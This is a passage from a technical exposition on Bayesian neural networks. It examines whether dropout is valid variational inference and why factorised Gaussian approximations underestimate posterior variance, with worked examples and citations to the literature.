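$$q(w) = p\,\delta_m + (1-p)\,\delta_0 ,$$

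where $\delta_m$ stands for a point mass at $m$. With $m = 2$ and $p = 0.5$, the weight is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it is densest around 1, a value that the weight never takes. A layer fed by $K$ units has $2^K$ point masses, one for each set of surviving units.

The sum that reaches a unit in the next layer is roughly Gaussian if many units feed it. Suppose 100 units each output 1 through a weight of 0.1, and each survives with probability 0.5. The sum has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5, and by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian, even though each weight can only be 0 or 0.1. A smooth, single-peaked spread of predictions is therefore not evidence that $q$ is Gaussian over the weights.

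### Gaussian dropout and its unusual prior

Gaussian dropout does fit a Gaussian, at least in one version. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, analysed it as variational inference. Write $\alpha$ for the variance of the noise, $(1-p)/p$. (Their own $p$ is the chance of dropping, so their formula is the other way up.) If every weight gets independent noise, then

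$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}(\theta,\ \alpha\theta^2),$$

where $\theta$ is the learned value. This is a factorised Gaussian, but a restricted one. With $p = 0.8$, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation is always half the mean: 1 for a weight with mean 2, and 0.01 for a weight with mean 0.02. An ordinary factorised Gaussian has a free width for every weight. Gaussian dropout at a fixed $\alpha$ can't represent a weight that is probably near zero but quite uncertain.

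The other version multiplies a whole row of weights by the same random number. This is closer to ordinary dropout and keeps the correlations within a row.

Gaussian dropout in its original form has no weight decay. Training adjusts $\theta$ only to raise the expected log-likelihood, which is one of the two terms of the ELBO. For this to count as maximising the ELBO, the other term, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})$, must not depend on $\theta$. Kingma and colleagues looked for a prior with that property. Write $w = \theta\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. Stretching a distribution by a factor $\theta$ adds $\ln|\theta|$ to its entropy. If the prior is $C/|w|$ for some constant $C$, the average of its negative logarithm also contains $\ln|\theta|$, and the two cancel:

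$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}) &= -H(\varepsilon) - \ln|\theta| + \ln|\theta| + \mathbb{E}\ln|\varepsilon| - \ln C \\
&= -H(\varepsilon) + \mathbb{E}\ln|\varepsilon| - \ln C .
\end{aligned}
$$

This is the log-uniform prior, which is flat in the logarithm of the weight's size. It puts as much probability mass on sizes between 0.01 and 0.1 as on sizes between 10 and 100. Kingma and colleagues showed that it is the only prior, among those fixed in advance, for which the cancellation works. They also interpreted it in terms of data compression. Floating-point numbers with random bits are roughly log-uniform, so the KL term acts as a limit on how many significant digits the weights carry.

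"Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick" chose its prior to fit the existing dropout algorithm. The resulting objective also covers the noise level $\alpha$, so training can learn it for each layer, unit or weight. The paper capped $\alpha$ at 1, equivalent to dropping half the units, because training got stuck at larger values. On MNIST, this "variational dropout" did at least as well as fixed noise, with the clearest gains in small networks. The best variant divided the KL term by three, which the ELBO does not justify.

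The local reparameterisation trick in their title is a way of sampling cheaply. Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Drawing separate weights for each training example needs a million random numbers per example. But the weights affect the output only through the sums they produce, and a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is itself Gaussian. For input values $a_i$, the sum $b$ reaching one unit follows

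$$b \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\sum_i a_i\theta_i,\ \ \alpha\sum_i a_i^2\theta_i^2\Big).$$

With inputs 1 and 2, learned weights 3 and −1, and $\alpha = 0.25$, the weighted sum has mean 1 and variance 0.25 × (9 + 4) = 3.25. Drawing the sums directly requires only a thousand random numbers per example, which in one implementation cut the time for one pass through the training data from 1,635 seconds to 7.4.

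The gradients were also less noisy than with the usual method, which draws one set of weights for a whole batch. A shared draw correlates the errors across examples, and the correlated noise doesn't average out as the batch grows. After ten passes through the data, the variance of the top layer's gradient was 7,800 with the trick and 49,000 with a shared draw.

### One learned vector and its projections

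Unlike a Gaussian, Bernoulli dropout's $q$ has many modes. The posterior of a neural network has many too, but Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that the modes of $q$ are an artefact of the method. If two weights have learned values 3 and 2 and are dropped independently, $q$ has point masses at the learned vector (3, 2), its projections onto the axes, (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the origin. Training on the data can change the learned vector, but that vector determines the other points. So $q$ has four points even if the posterior has one peak, and if the posterior has peaks at (3, 2) and (−3, −2), no learned vector puts a point on both.

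(Le Folgoc and colleagues describe dropping individual weights. Ordinary dropout removes whole rows, which gives fewer projections, but the argument is the same.)

They tested this on a small regression problem. The model was a weighted sum of ten bell-shaped functions with evenly spaced centres. They drew the true weights from a standard Gaussian and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the observations. Because the model is linear in its ten weights, the posterior is an exact, known Gaussian. Dropout's $q$ consists of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ point masses, none of them at the true weights. They scored each approximation by the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, with the posterior as $p$:

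| Approximation | Forward KL |
|---|---|
| Single point (posterior mode) | infinite |
| MC dropout | infinite |
| Factorised Gaussian | 3.19 |
| Gaussian with rank-1 correlations | 1.70 |
| Gaussian with rank-2 correlations | 3.80 |
| Gaussian with rank-4 correlations | 4.25 |
| Gaussian with full-rank correlations | 0.84 |

The finite scores are less precise than their two decimals suggest. A full-rank Gaussian can match a Gaussian posterior exactly, so its score should be zero, and the 0.84 must be leftover optimisation error. The rank-2 and rank-4 families include every factorised Gaussian, yet they scored worse than the factorised fit. This may be partly because the fits minimised the divergence in the opposite direction from the one scored. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that all the Gaussians performed similarly here.

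Dropout's infinite score doesn't show that it approximates the posterior badly. Any $q$ made of finitely many points has an infinite forward KL from a continuous posterior, because the posterior gives probability to regions where $q$ has none. Ten thousand exact draws from the posterior, weighted equally, would also score infinity and give probability zero to the true weights. HMC, the reference method, therefore fails this test as badly as dropout does. Variational inference also minimises a different divergence, not the forward KL.

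Dropout can still fit the posterior poorly under a fairer measure, such as the Wasserstein distance, which is finite for point masses. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Take a regression with a single weight, a standard Gaussian prior and noise of variance 1, where the squared inputs sum to 99 and the products of inputs and outputs sum to 200. The exact posterior has mean 200/100 = 2 and standard deviation 0.1. In the chapter *Deep Insights* of his thesis, Gal solves dropout for linear regression, and with one weight the best learned value is also 2, whatever the keep probability. With a keep probability of $p = 0.9$, dropout therefore puts 0.9 of its probability at 2 and 0.1 at zero, which is twenty posterior standard deviations away. Its Wasserstein distance from the posterior is 0.24. A single point at 2 would be at a distance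 of 0.08, so the extra point at zero makes the fit worse.

A model with one weight is an extreme case, since dropping that weight removes the whole model. In a wide network each unit matters less, and training adapts the other units to its absence. Le Folgoc and colleagues are still right about the structure of $q$, and their point does not depend on the infinite divergence. The data determine one vector, and the user's choice of $p$ determines how much probability goes to each of its projections.

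### A posterior with infinite mass

Gaussian dropout with independent noise avoids point masses, but its prior, $C/|w|$, is improper. Its integral is infinite, so no choice of $C$ makes it a probability distribution. An improper prior can be harmless if the resulting posterior has a finite integral, but Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, proved that for neural networks the posterior's integral is generally infinite too.

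Their example has one weight. A logistic regression gives the outcome $y = 1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-xw})$, and there is one observation, with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. The evidence, which has to be finite for the posterior to exist, is

$$p(D) = \int \frac{C}{|w|}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}\,dw .$$

For positive $w$ the second factor is at least one half, so the integral from $a$ to $b$ is at least $\tfrac{C}{2}\ln(b/a)$. This bound grows without limit as $a$ approaches zero or $b$ goes to infinity. More data can make the integral converge at large $w$, but usually not at zero. It diverges at zero whenever the likelihood is continuous and positive at $w = 0$, which holds for standard networks with ReLU or sigmoid units.

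Hron and colleagues found in their 2018 paper that if the prior is cut off at some very small and very large sizes, as a computer's number format does anyway, the posterior depends on where the cuts are. Kingma and colleagues put the range of weight sizes at about $2^{-8}$ to $2^{8}$ in single precision and $2^{-11}$ to $2^{11}$ in double precision. With those limits, the posterior mean of $w$ after the one observation is about 23 in single precision and 134 in double. The real formats have far wider ranges, which makes the problem worse. Depending on how the range is widened, the mean can approach zero, any chosen positive number, or infinity.

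*Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the KL term can be computed up to an unknown constant, so training can still run. The paper's method lets $\alpha$ grow very large for some weights and then deletes those weights. But the posterior that $q$ is supposed to approximate doesn't exist, so we can't use Bayes' theorem to explain why the deletions work, and the spread of $q$ no longer represents posterior uncertainty.

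Hron and colleagues propose reading the objective as penalised maximum likelihood, which fits the data while penalising unwanted solutions. The penalty, which they derived exactly, depends only on the ratio of the squared mean to the variance, and it always falls as the noise grows relative to the mean. The likelihood term favours weights that fit the data. Balancing the two well could give accurate networks without a posterior, much as the lasso, a standard penalty in statistics, sets coefficients to zero without one. On this reading, the strength of the penalty can be chosen freely, so dividing it by three is as legitimate as any other choice.

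Several authors have replaced the prior instead. *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes* (2018) gives each weight a proper Gaussian prior with mean zero and a variance $v$ learned from the data. The divergence from $\mathcal{N}(\theta, \alpha\theta^2)$ to that prior is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{v}{\alpha\theta^2} + \frac{\theta^2+\alpha\theta^2}{v} - 1\right].$$

The divergence is smallest when the prior variance is $v = \theta^2 + \alpha\theta^2$, where it equals $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/\alpha)$, which again does not depend on $\theta$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the value is 0.80 for every weight. In experiments, the resulting method behaved almost exactly like the one with the log-uniform prior. The drawback is that the prior is fitted to the data, with one adjustable variance per weight, which makes it much weaker than a belief fixed beforehand. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical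 Prior* (2018) instead puts a further distribution over the prior's parameters, and it also recovers Gaussian dropout at a fixed rate.

Recent papers still choose priors that keep the learned weights out of the KL term. *BARNN* (2025), a Bayesian network for sequences, uses a Gaussian prior whose mean and width are both multiples of the learned weight, so the weight cancels from the KL term. In *BaLoRA* (2026), a method for adapting large models, the KL term depends only on the noise level and a dropout rate set in the prior.

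### Distributions on points and lines

Bernoulli dropout has a proper Gaussian prior, so its posterior exists, but the KL divergence from $q$ to that posterior is undefined, or infinite by the usual convention. The divergence compares the densities of the two distributions, which requires $q$ to give probability zero to every set that has probability zero under the posterior. In the example above, $q$ gives probability 0.9 to a weight being exactly 2, an event that has probability zero under a continuous posterior. The same problem occurs for every learned value, so the divergence cannot be used to choose between networks.

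Gaussian dropout with shared noise has the same defect in a milder form. If a row has learned weights (2, 3), every draw is a multiple of that vector and lies on one line through the origin. A line has no area, so a posterior with a density over the plane gives it probability zero. Hron and colleagues mention one fix, treating only the random multipliers as unknowns and the learned weights as fixed parameters of the model. The ELBO is then valid for the multipliers, but it doesn't penalize the learned weights, which are nearly all of the network's parameters, and this makes overfitting more likely.

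Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried to remove the defect by correlating the multipliers of different rows through a learned rotation, with a proper Gaussian prior on the weights. They state that the resulting $q$ no longer sits on a set of measure zero. This can be true for a layer with a single output, but it fails with more outputs because a rotation adds no dimensions. For example, two units with three outgoing weights each have six weights in total but only two random multipliers, so the draws still lie in a two-dimensional subset of a six-dimensional space. The objective they finally train with stays finite because it leaves out the dependence between the columns of the weight matrix, which is what makes the divergence infinite.

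### The limit of both repairs

To make the divergence defined, Gal and Ghahramani replaced each point with a narrow Gaussian. In *Deep Insights*, Gal instead replaces the continuous prior with one on a fine grid, such as the numbers a computer can represent. Both $q$ and the prior then have probabilities at the same points, so the KL divergence is an ordinary sum.

Gal notes that the terms involving $m$ and $p$ are the same as with blurring, and describes the grid's bound as tighter. That tightness comes from the number format, though. If the grid has spacing $\Delta$, the prior probability of each weight's grid point is about the prior density there times $\Delta$. The divergence therefore contains $-\ln\Delta$ per weight, just as the blurred version contains $-\ln s$, and it grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

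Hron and colleagues proved that the two repairs lead to the same place. In either case one subtracts a term that depends only on the number of weights and on the blur or the spacing, and then lets the blur or spacing shrink to zero. What remains is

$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p(w_i)},$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that $q$ gives to the point $w_i$, and $p(w_i)$ is the posterior's density there. They call it the quasi-KL divergence. A version with an integral covers distributions on lines and planes. Since the subtracted term is the same for every setting of the learned weights, removing it doesn't affect which setting is best.

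Like the ordinary KL divergence, which it resembles, the formula requires knowing the posterior only up to a constant factor, and both it and its gradients can be estimated from random samples. It also gives a sensible answer in a case simple enough to check by hand. When Hron and colleagues used it to approximate a Gaussian in several dimensions with one confined to a line, the best line lay along the direction of greatest variance, as in principal component analysis.

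The fraction inside the quasi-KL divides a probability by a density, so the quasi-KL can be negative, and a value of zero has no special meaning. In the one-weight example, the posterior's density at 2 is 3.99, so an approximation that puts all its probability there has a quasi-KL of $\ln(1/3.99) = -1.38$. Dropout with $p = 0.9$ has a quasi-KL of 18.3, mostly because a tenth of its probability is at zero. The difference between the two values is informative, but neither value measures distance from the posterior.

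Densities also depend on how one writes the parameters. Describing a weight by its logarithm, for example, changes the density by a different factor at each point, which can change which points have the highest density. This affects the search for a posterior's mode but not the ordinary KL divergence. Le Folgoc and colleagues make a related criticism when they call dropout a modal approximation, one that is sensitive to points where the density is high but not to how much probability surrounds them.

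Without the ordinary divergence, the ELBO also no longer bounds the evidence, and people rely on that bound when they choose prior settings by maximizing the ELBO. With the quasi-KL in its place, the objective's upper bound is the logarithm of a sum, over dropout's own points, of the prior density times the likelihood. A prior setting can therefore score well because it suits those points, even if it explains the data poorly.

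Without blurring, the objective has no best value for the prior length-scale $l$, since a larger $l$ can always score higher. The prior density at zero is proportional to $l$ for each weight. If the learned weights are all zero, raising $l$ from 1 to 100 in a network with 1,000 weights therefore adds 1,000 × ln 100, about 4,600, to the objective, although the predictions are as bad as before. The true evidence instead levels off at the probability of the data under zero weights as $l$ grows. Blurring gives the objective an optimum, but it is near $l = 1/s$, or $10^{33}$ for Gal and Ghahramani's example width. Gal also concludes in *Deep Insights* that, for a small enough blur, the prior term outweighs the likelihood and the model predicts the average output everywhere.

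Gal's experiments with other settings gave mixed results. He trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units at different dropout rates and compared the ELBO with the log-likelihood on test data. At a noise precision of 50, the two rose and fell together. At a precision of 10, dropping half the units gave a higher ELBO but a lower test log-likelihood than dropping none. Gal lists several possible reasons, including badly specified constants in the ELBO and too little data for the size of the model. In practice he chose such settings by held-out performance, and Hron and colleagues suggest that the missing bound made this necessary.

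None of this changes a trained network, because the objective that Gal and Ghahramani optimise has the same gradients, with respect to the learned weights, as the quasi-KL version. Dropout with weight decay therefore minimises a well-defined quantity, which is a fair defence of the derivation. But Hron and colleagues leave open whether the minimum is a good approximation to the posterior.

### Dropout as a change to the prior

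One can also give up the claim that the random masks belong to $q$. Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2018), in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*, put them in the model instead. Suppose an underlying weight $v$ has a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma_0^2$, and the network uses $w = zv$, where $z$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The prior on the weight that the network actually uses is then

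$$p\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_0^2) + (1-p)\,\delta_0 .$$

Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior. The spike at zero represents the belief that some weights are unnecessary, and the wide slab covers the rest. The result is exact for any non-linearity because the mask multiplies the weight before any other operation. All of a unit's outgoing weights share one $z$. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) had already made the connection, and traced the same construction to a late-1990s method for selecting variables in linear regression. Other kinds of noise give different priors.

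In this model, the log likelihood for given underlying weights $v$ is the logarithm of an average over masks, $\log \mathbb{E}_z[p(D|v,z)]$. Dropout training instead uses the average of the logarithm, $\mathbb{E}_z[\log p(D|v,z)]$, which is never larger. The gap is of the same kind as the one between the log evidence (−2.30) and the even split's ELBO (−2.81) in the toy case with settings A and B. With the log prior added as weight decay, dropout training maximises a lower bound on the log posterior density of $v$, up to a constant. It finds a point estimate of $v$, with no distribution around it.

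The masks keep their prior probabilities. Le Folgoc and colleagues interpret dropout the same way and call it a naive approximation, since a Bayesian treatment would update the masks too. In the one-weight example, the likelihood is $e^{202}$ times as high with the weight at 2 as with the weight dropped. The posterior probability of dropping the weight is therefore practically zero, yet dropout drops it in a tenth of its passes. On this view, the spread of MC dropout's predictions measures how much the fitted network depends on units that the prior leaves out at random.

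Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the objection to the log-uniform prior does not apply to their account, because spike-and-slab priors are proper and well studied. This holds only with weight decay, since their formula gives an improper prior without it. Their account also fits the practice of setting the dropout rate by hand, since a prior is supposed to be fixed. But it justifies dropout as a way of training and gives no reason to treat the spread of predictions across dropout passes as posterior uncertainty. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves describe the fit as a poor posterior approximation.

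Giving more weight to masks that explain the data better tightens the bound. This weighting had the best test log-likelihood on five of seven small regression datasets, compared with Gal and Ghahramani's published results for ordinary dropout. A variant that weights masks by rank had the smallest prediction error on five.

Gal worked in the opposite direction in *Deep Insights*. He started from a spike-and-slab prior on each row and looked for the best-fitting $q$ that treats rows as independent. After approximating the likelihood's contribution by a Gaussian, he got a spike at zero plus a Gaussian around a learned vector, which is close to dropout's shape. But the chance of dropping a row, which is constant in dropout, now falls steeply as the learned weights grow relative to the Gaussian's width, so important rows are almost never dropped. The formula for that chance was numerically unstable,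 and Gal left the method for future work.

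## Why does a single Gaussian fitted this way come out too narrow?

A Gaussian with an adjustable width for every weight has no point masses, so its KL divergence from the posterior is normally finite. But the fitted Gaussian tends to be narrower than the posterior. This is partly because of the formula for the divergence and partly because of what the approximating family cannot represent, which may be correlations between weights or more than one peak.

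### What the formula penalises

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the integral of $q\log(q/p)$ over weight space, where $p$ is the posterior. If $q$ puts 1% of its probability in a region where its density is $e^{500}$ times the posterior's, that region adds 0.01 × 500 = 5 to the divergence. A region where the posterior has probability but $q$ has almost none adds almost nothing, because the logarithm is multiplied by a $q$ close to zero.

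Leaving out part of the posterior still increases the reverse KL indirectly, because $q$ must integrate to 1 and the missing probability has to go elsewhere. If $q$ equals the posterior scaled up by $1/c$ inside a region containing a fraction $c$ of the posterior's probability, and is zero outside it, then $q/p$ is $1/c$ wherever $q$ is positive and the reverse KL is $\ln(1/c)$. This is 0.69 when $q$ misses half of the posterior and only 2.3 when it misses nine-tenths, however far away the missing part is. The forward KL is infinite in both cases.

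Errors in width show the same asymmetry. If the posterior is a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1, and $q$ has the same mean and variance $v$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(v - 1 - \ln v)$. This is 0.32 when $q$ has half the posterior's standard deviation and 0.81 when it has twice. The divergence is zero at $v = 1$, so the asymmetry does no harm when the family contains the posterior. It matters when no available $q$ matches the posterior, because the minimisation then tends to produce one that puts too little probability in places where the posterior has some.

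### Correlated weights

Suppose two inputs of a linear model almost always have opposite values. The data then determine the difference between their weights quite precisely but constrain the sum only weakly. The two weights therefore have a strong positive correlation in the posterior, which a factorised Gaussian cannot represent.

What it does instead has an exact formula when the posterior is Gaussian. Let the posterior have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let $\Lambda = \Sigma^{-1}$ be its precision matrix. Let $q$ have mean $\nu$ and a separate variance $\psi_i$ for each weight. Then

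$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \tfrac12(\nu-\mu)^\top\Lambda(\nu-\mu) + \tfrac12\sum_i\left(\Lambda_{ii}\psi_i - \ln\psi_i\right) + \text{constant}.$$

Only the diagonal of $\Lambda$ appears in the sum. The weights are independent under $q$, so the products of their deviations average to zero and the off-diagonal entries drop out. The first term is smallest at $\nu = \mu$, so the fitted mean is correct. Differentiating with respect to $\psi_i$ gives $\Lambda_{ii} - 1/\psi_i = 0$, and therefore

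$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}.$$

*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) bases its analysis on this solution. Here $1/\Lambda_{ii}$ is the variance that weight $i$ would have if we knew all the other weights exactly. The true variance also includes our uncertainty about those weights.

For two weights with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ are $1/(1-\rho^2)$, so the fitted variance is $1-\rho^2$. This is 0.19 when $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.02 when $\rho = 0.99$. A 95% interval from the fitted Gaussian contains the weight with a probability of only 61% when $\rho = 0.9$ and 22% when $\rho = 0.99$.

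At $\rho = 0.9$ the posterior is a ridge, with variance 1.9 along the direction in which both weights rise together and 0.1 across it. Because $q$ has to be circular here, giving it the correct variance of 1 for each weight would put much of its probability off the sides of the ridge. The divergence would then be 3.43, compared with 0.83 for the fit with variance 0.19. That fit's variance is a tenth of the posterior's along the ridge and almost twice the posterior's across it.

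A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would fit this posterior exactly, with a divergence of zero, so the narrowness here comes entirely from the assumption of independence. But a full covariance matrix for a million weights has about $5 \times 10^{11}$ separate entries.

Margossian and Saul proved that for any Gaussian posterior with correlations, the factorised fit never overestimates a weight's variance and underestimates at least one. The fit also has lower entropy than the posterior, by an amount equal to the minimised divergence. In the two-weight example, the smaller variances reduce the entropy by 1.66, but ignoring the correlation adds back 0.83, because independent weights are more spread out jointly than correlated ones with the same variances.

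These two effects can nearly cancel. If $d$ weights all have correlation $\varepsilon$ with each other, each fitted variance is the true one multiplied by

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,(1+(d-1)\varepsilon)}{1+(d-2)\varepsilon},$$

which approaches $1-\varepsilon$ as $d$ grows. With 100 weights and a correlation of 0.9, every fitted variance is about a tenth of the true one. The entropy shortfall is about 2.9 in total, or 0.03 per weight, compared with 0.42 per weight when there are two. A small divergence per weight is therefore no evidence that the variances are right.

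### Too narrow over weights, too wide over predictions

In the ridge example, the difference between the two weights has a posterior variance of 0.2, but the factorised fit gives it a variance of 0.38. Predictions that depend on the difference are therefore less certain than they should be. Predictions that depend on the sum are too certain, because the fit gives the sum a variance of 0.38 instead of 3.8.

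Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved that in Bayesian linear regression the overestimates fall where the training data are concentrated. A short calculation shows why. Let the noise variance be $\sigma^2$ and let the prior give every weight the same precision $a$. Then for $d$ weights and training inputs $x_k$,

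$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(x_k\cdot w) + a\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i) = d .$$

The equation holds for the exact posterior, and also for the factorised fit because $\psi_i\Lambda_{ii} = 1$ for every weight. The second sum is smaller under the factorised fit, so the first must be larger. Because the fit underestimates the weights' variances, it overestimates the average predictive variance at the training inputs.

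Odgers and colleagues also constructed a case in which the fitted Gaussian's predictions for inputs like the training data are at least as uncertain as the prior's. They connect this result with the cold posterior effect, the finding that artificially sharpened posteriors often predict better, and argue that sharpening can correct the overestimate of uncertainty. The theorem is for linear regression. The identity above no longer holds in a network, because the predictions depend non-linearly on the weights.

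### More than one peak

Now take a posterior over a single weight, where there are no correlations to ignore. Let it be an equal mixture of two Gaussians, each with variance 1, centred at −4 and 4. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 + 4² = 17.

A Gaussian with mean 4 and variance 1 fits one peak and misses the other half of the posterior. Its density is twice the posterior's almost everywhere it has probability, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. A Gaussian centred at 0 can cover both peaks only by also covering the gap between them, and the best one, with variance 12.1, has a divergence of 1.87. Variational inference therefore fits one peak and gives a variance of about 1, one-seventeenth of the true value.

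The forward KL reverses the ranking. Its only term that depends on $q$ is the posterior average of $-\log q$, which for a Gaussian $q$ is smallest when the mean and variance match the posterior's.

| Gaussian | $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 4, variance 1 | 0.69 | 15.3 |
| Mean 0, variance 12.1 | 1.87 | 0.76 |
| Mean 0, variance 17 | 2.10 | 0.72 |

The fit with variance 17 puts 37% of its probability between −2 and 2, where the posterior has 2%, and its density is highest at 0, where the posterior has almost none. In a network, weights drawn from this middle region could predict badly even though the fit's mean and variance match the posterior's exactly. A single Gaussian describes two separated peaks poorly whichever direction of the divergence is minimized.

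Moving the peaks apart makes the wide fit steadily worse but doesn't change the narrow one. With centres at −40 and 40, the best Gaussian centred between them has a divergence of about 290, while one sitting on a single peak still has a divergence of 0.69. When the peaks are close, one Gaussian covers both. With centres at −1.5 and 1.5, the posterior still has two peaks, but the best fit lies between them. Its variance is 2.94, against a true variance of 3.25, and its divergence is only 0.07. When the centres are about 5.6 apart, the best fit switches from covering both peaks to sitting on one, and its variance drops abruptly from nearly 7 to 1.

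A more flexible $q$ could have two peaks, which solves the problem in one dimension but may not in several if $q$ still treats the weights as independent. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, studied factorised distributions whose factors can have any shape. Suppose the posterior has one peak at $(-m,-m)$ and another at $(m,m)$. If $q$ makes each weight positive with probability one half, independence puts a quarter of its probability in each quadrant, so half lies in the two quadrants where the posterior has almost none.

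They proved that when two components are far enough apart along at least two coordinates, every best factorised fit gives almost all its probability to one of them. For equal components of variance 1 in two dimensions, their bound implies that when $m$ is at least 2.36, the fit puts at most 5% of its probability in one of the two occupied quadrants. This is a property of the optimum, so a better optimiser cannot avoid it. In their experiment with $m = 3$, the starting point determined which peak the fit converged to.

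If the components do not overlap and are themselves factorised, the best fit describes only the component with more probability. A small change in the split, from 51:49 to 49:51, therefore switches the fit from one component to the other.

Sheng and colleagues address this by learning a rotation of the coordinates along with the factorised distribution. In the two-peak example, rotating by 45 degrees puts both peaks along one axis, and a factorised distribution can then represent the posterior exactly. They leave posteriors with more than two components to future work. The method also needs factors that can have two peaks, since a rotated Gaussian still has only one.

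*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) analyses a two-peaked Gaussian mixture, where training by gradient descent can collapse onto one peak even when the approximating family is rich enough to represent both. Annealing flattens the posterior early in training and gradually restores it. With a suitable schedule, this prevents collapse, including in settings where it is otherwise unavoidable. Annealing is of limited use for a single Gaussian, which can still fit only one of the peaks at the end of training.

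### Exceptions to the rule

In *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of his thesis, Gal makes the much broader claim that every variational technique underestimates uncertainty unless the family contains the true posterior. His immediate evidence comes from a dropout network fitted to a solar irradiance record with missing segments. The network's uncertainty grew in the gaps, as it should, but far less than a Gaussian process's did. Gal also notes that the network's settings implied an extremely high noise precision, so the choice of divergence is not the only possible reason.

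A single Gaussian fitted this way is not always too narrow. Margossian and Saul cite a counterexample from *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, in which Turner and Sahani (2011) fitted a Gaussian to a mixture of heavily overlapping Gaussians and found that the fit had too much entropy. For the mixture with centres at −1.5 and 1.5, the fit is too narrow when measured by variance (2.94 against 3.25) but slightly too wide when measured by entropy (1.96 against 1.95), because it fills in the dip between the peaks.

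A fitted variance can also be too large. Margossian and Saul fitted factorised Gaussians to the posteriors of five statistical models and compared them with long sampling runs. In a model of coaching effects in eight schools, some of the fitted variances were larger than the true ones. But averaged over each model's parameters, the variances were too small in all five models. This is a good reason to expect the fitted Gaussian to be too narrow in practice, though the variance of any particular weight could still be too large.

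The theorem doesn't cover Bernoulli dropout. The spread of its $q$ follows from the learned weights and a keep probability set by hand, so there is no width parameter for the minimisation to shrink. In the one-weight regression of the previous section, dropout's standard deviation is 0.6, six times the posterior's.

A poor fit can still recover some properties of the posterior. *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference* (2025) shows that if the posterior has certain symmetries, minimising any of several divergences recovers its mean and correlation matrix, though the overall width can still be wrong. *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) extends the approach by examining which statistics a given symmetry guarantees will be recovered. Symmetry alone is not enough, because the mixture with peaks at −4 and 4 is symmetric about 0, but its best fit has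 a mean of 4 or −4.

### What happens with a lot of data

Under regularity conditions, a posterior over a fixed number of parameters approaches a Gaussian as the data accumulate (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). This suggests that a Gaussian fit might become exact in that limit.

Wang and Blei (2017), in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*, proved that a fitted Gaussian with a full covariance matrix concentrates on the true parameters and has the right covariance in the limit of infinite data, at least for models without additional unknowns for each data point. A factorised Gaussian also concentrates on the true parameters, but its variances approach the inverse diagonal of the precision matrix, as in the derivation above. If two parameters keep a posterior correlation of 0.9, the fitted and true variances both shrink towards zero as the amount of data grows, but the fitted variance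 stays at 19% of the true one.

(Wang and Blei's introduction says that the factorised fit recovers the marginal variance. Their own lemma contradicts this: it is the precisions that match.)

*Frequentist Asymptotics of Variational Laplace* (2025) also concludes that we cannot expect the right precision matrix in the limit unless the variational family includes all Gaussians.

How much data is enough? Katsevich and Rigollet (2023), in *On the Approximation Accuracy of Gaussian Variational Inference*, bounded the error of a full-covariance fit with $d$ parameters and $n$ observations. Measured in units of the posterior's own width, and up to factors that depend on the model:

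- The error in the mean is of order $(d/\sqrt n)^3$.
- The error in the covariance is of order $(d/\sqrt n)^2$.
- The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, is of order $d/\sqrt n$.

With 10 parameters and 10,000 observations, $d/\sqrt n$ is 0.1, so the three errors are of order 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the posterior's highest peak and takes its width from the curvature there. Its errors in covariance and total variation are of the same order as those above, but its error in the mean is of order 0.1, a hundred times larger.

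The bounds are small only when $n$ is much larger than $d^2$. A network with a thousand weights would need far more than a million training examples, and one with a million weights far more than $10^{12}$. The theorem also assumes that the posterior has a single highest peak, which is false for a network with duplicate peaks, and that its logarithm has four continuous derivatives, which is false for a network with ReLU units. Katsevich and Rigollet's result therefore explains why Gaussian fits work well for models like logistic regression with plenty of data, but it doesn't guarantee that they work well for neural networks.

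### Changing the divergence

If the direction of the KL divergence favours narrow fits, a natural reply is to minimise something else. The $\alpha$-divergences form a scale between the two directions:

$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1 - \int p(w)^\alpha\, q(w)^{1-\alpha}\,dw\right).$$

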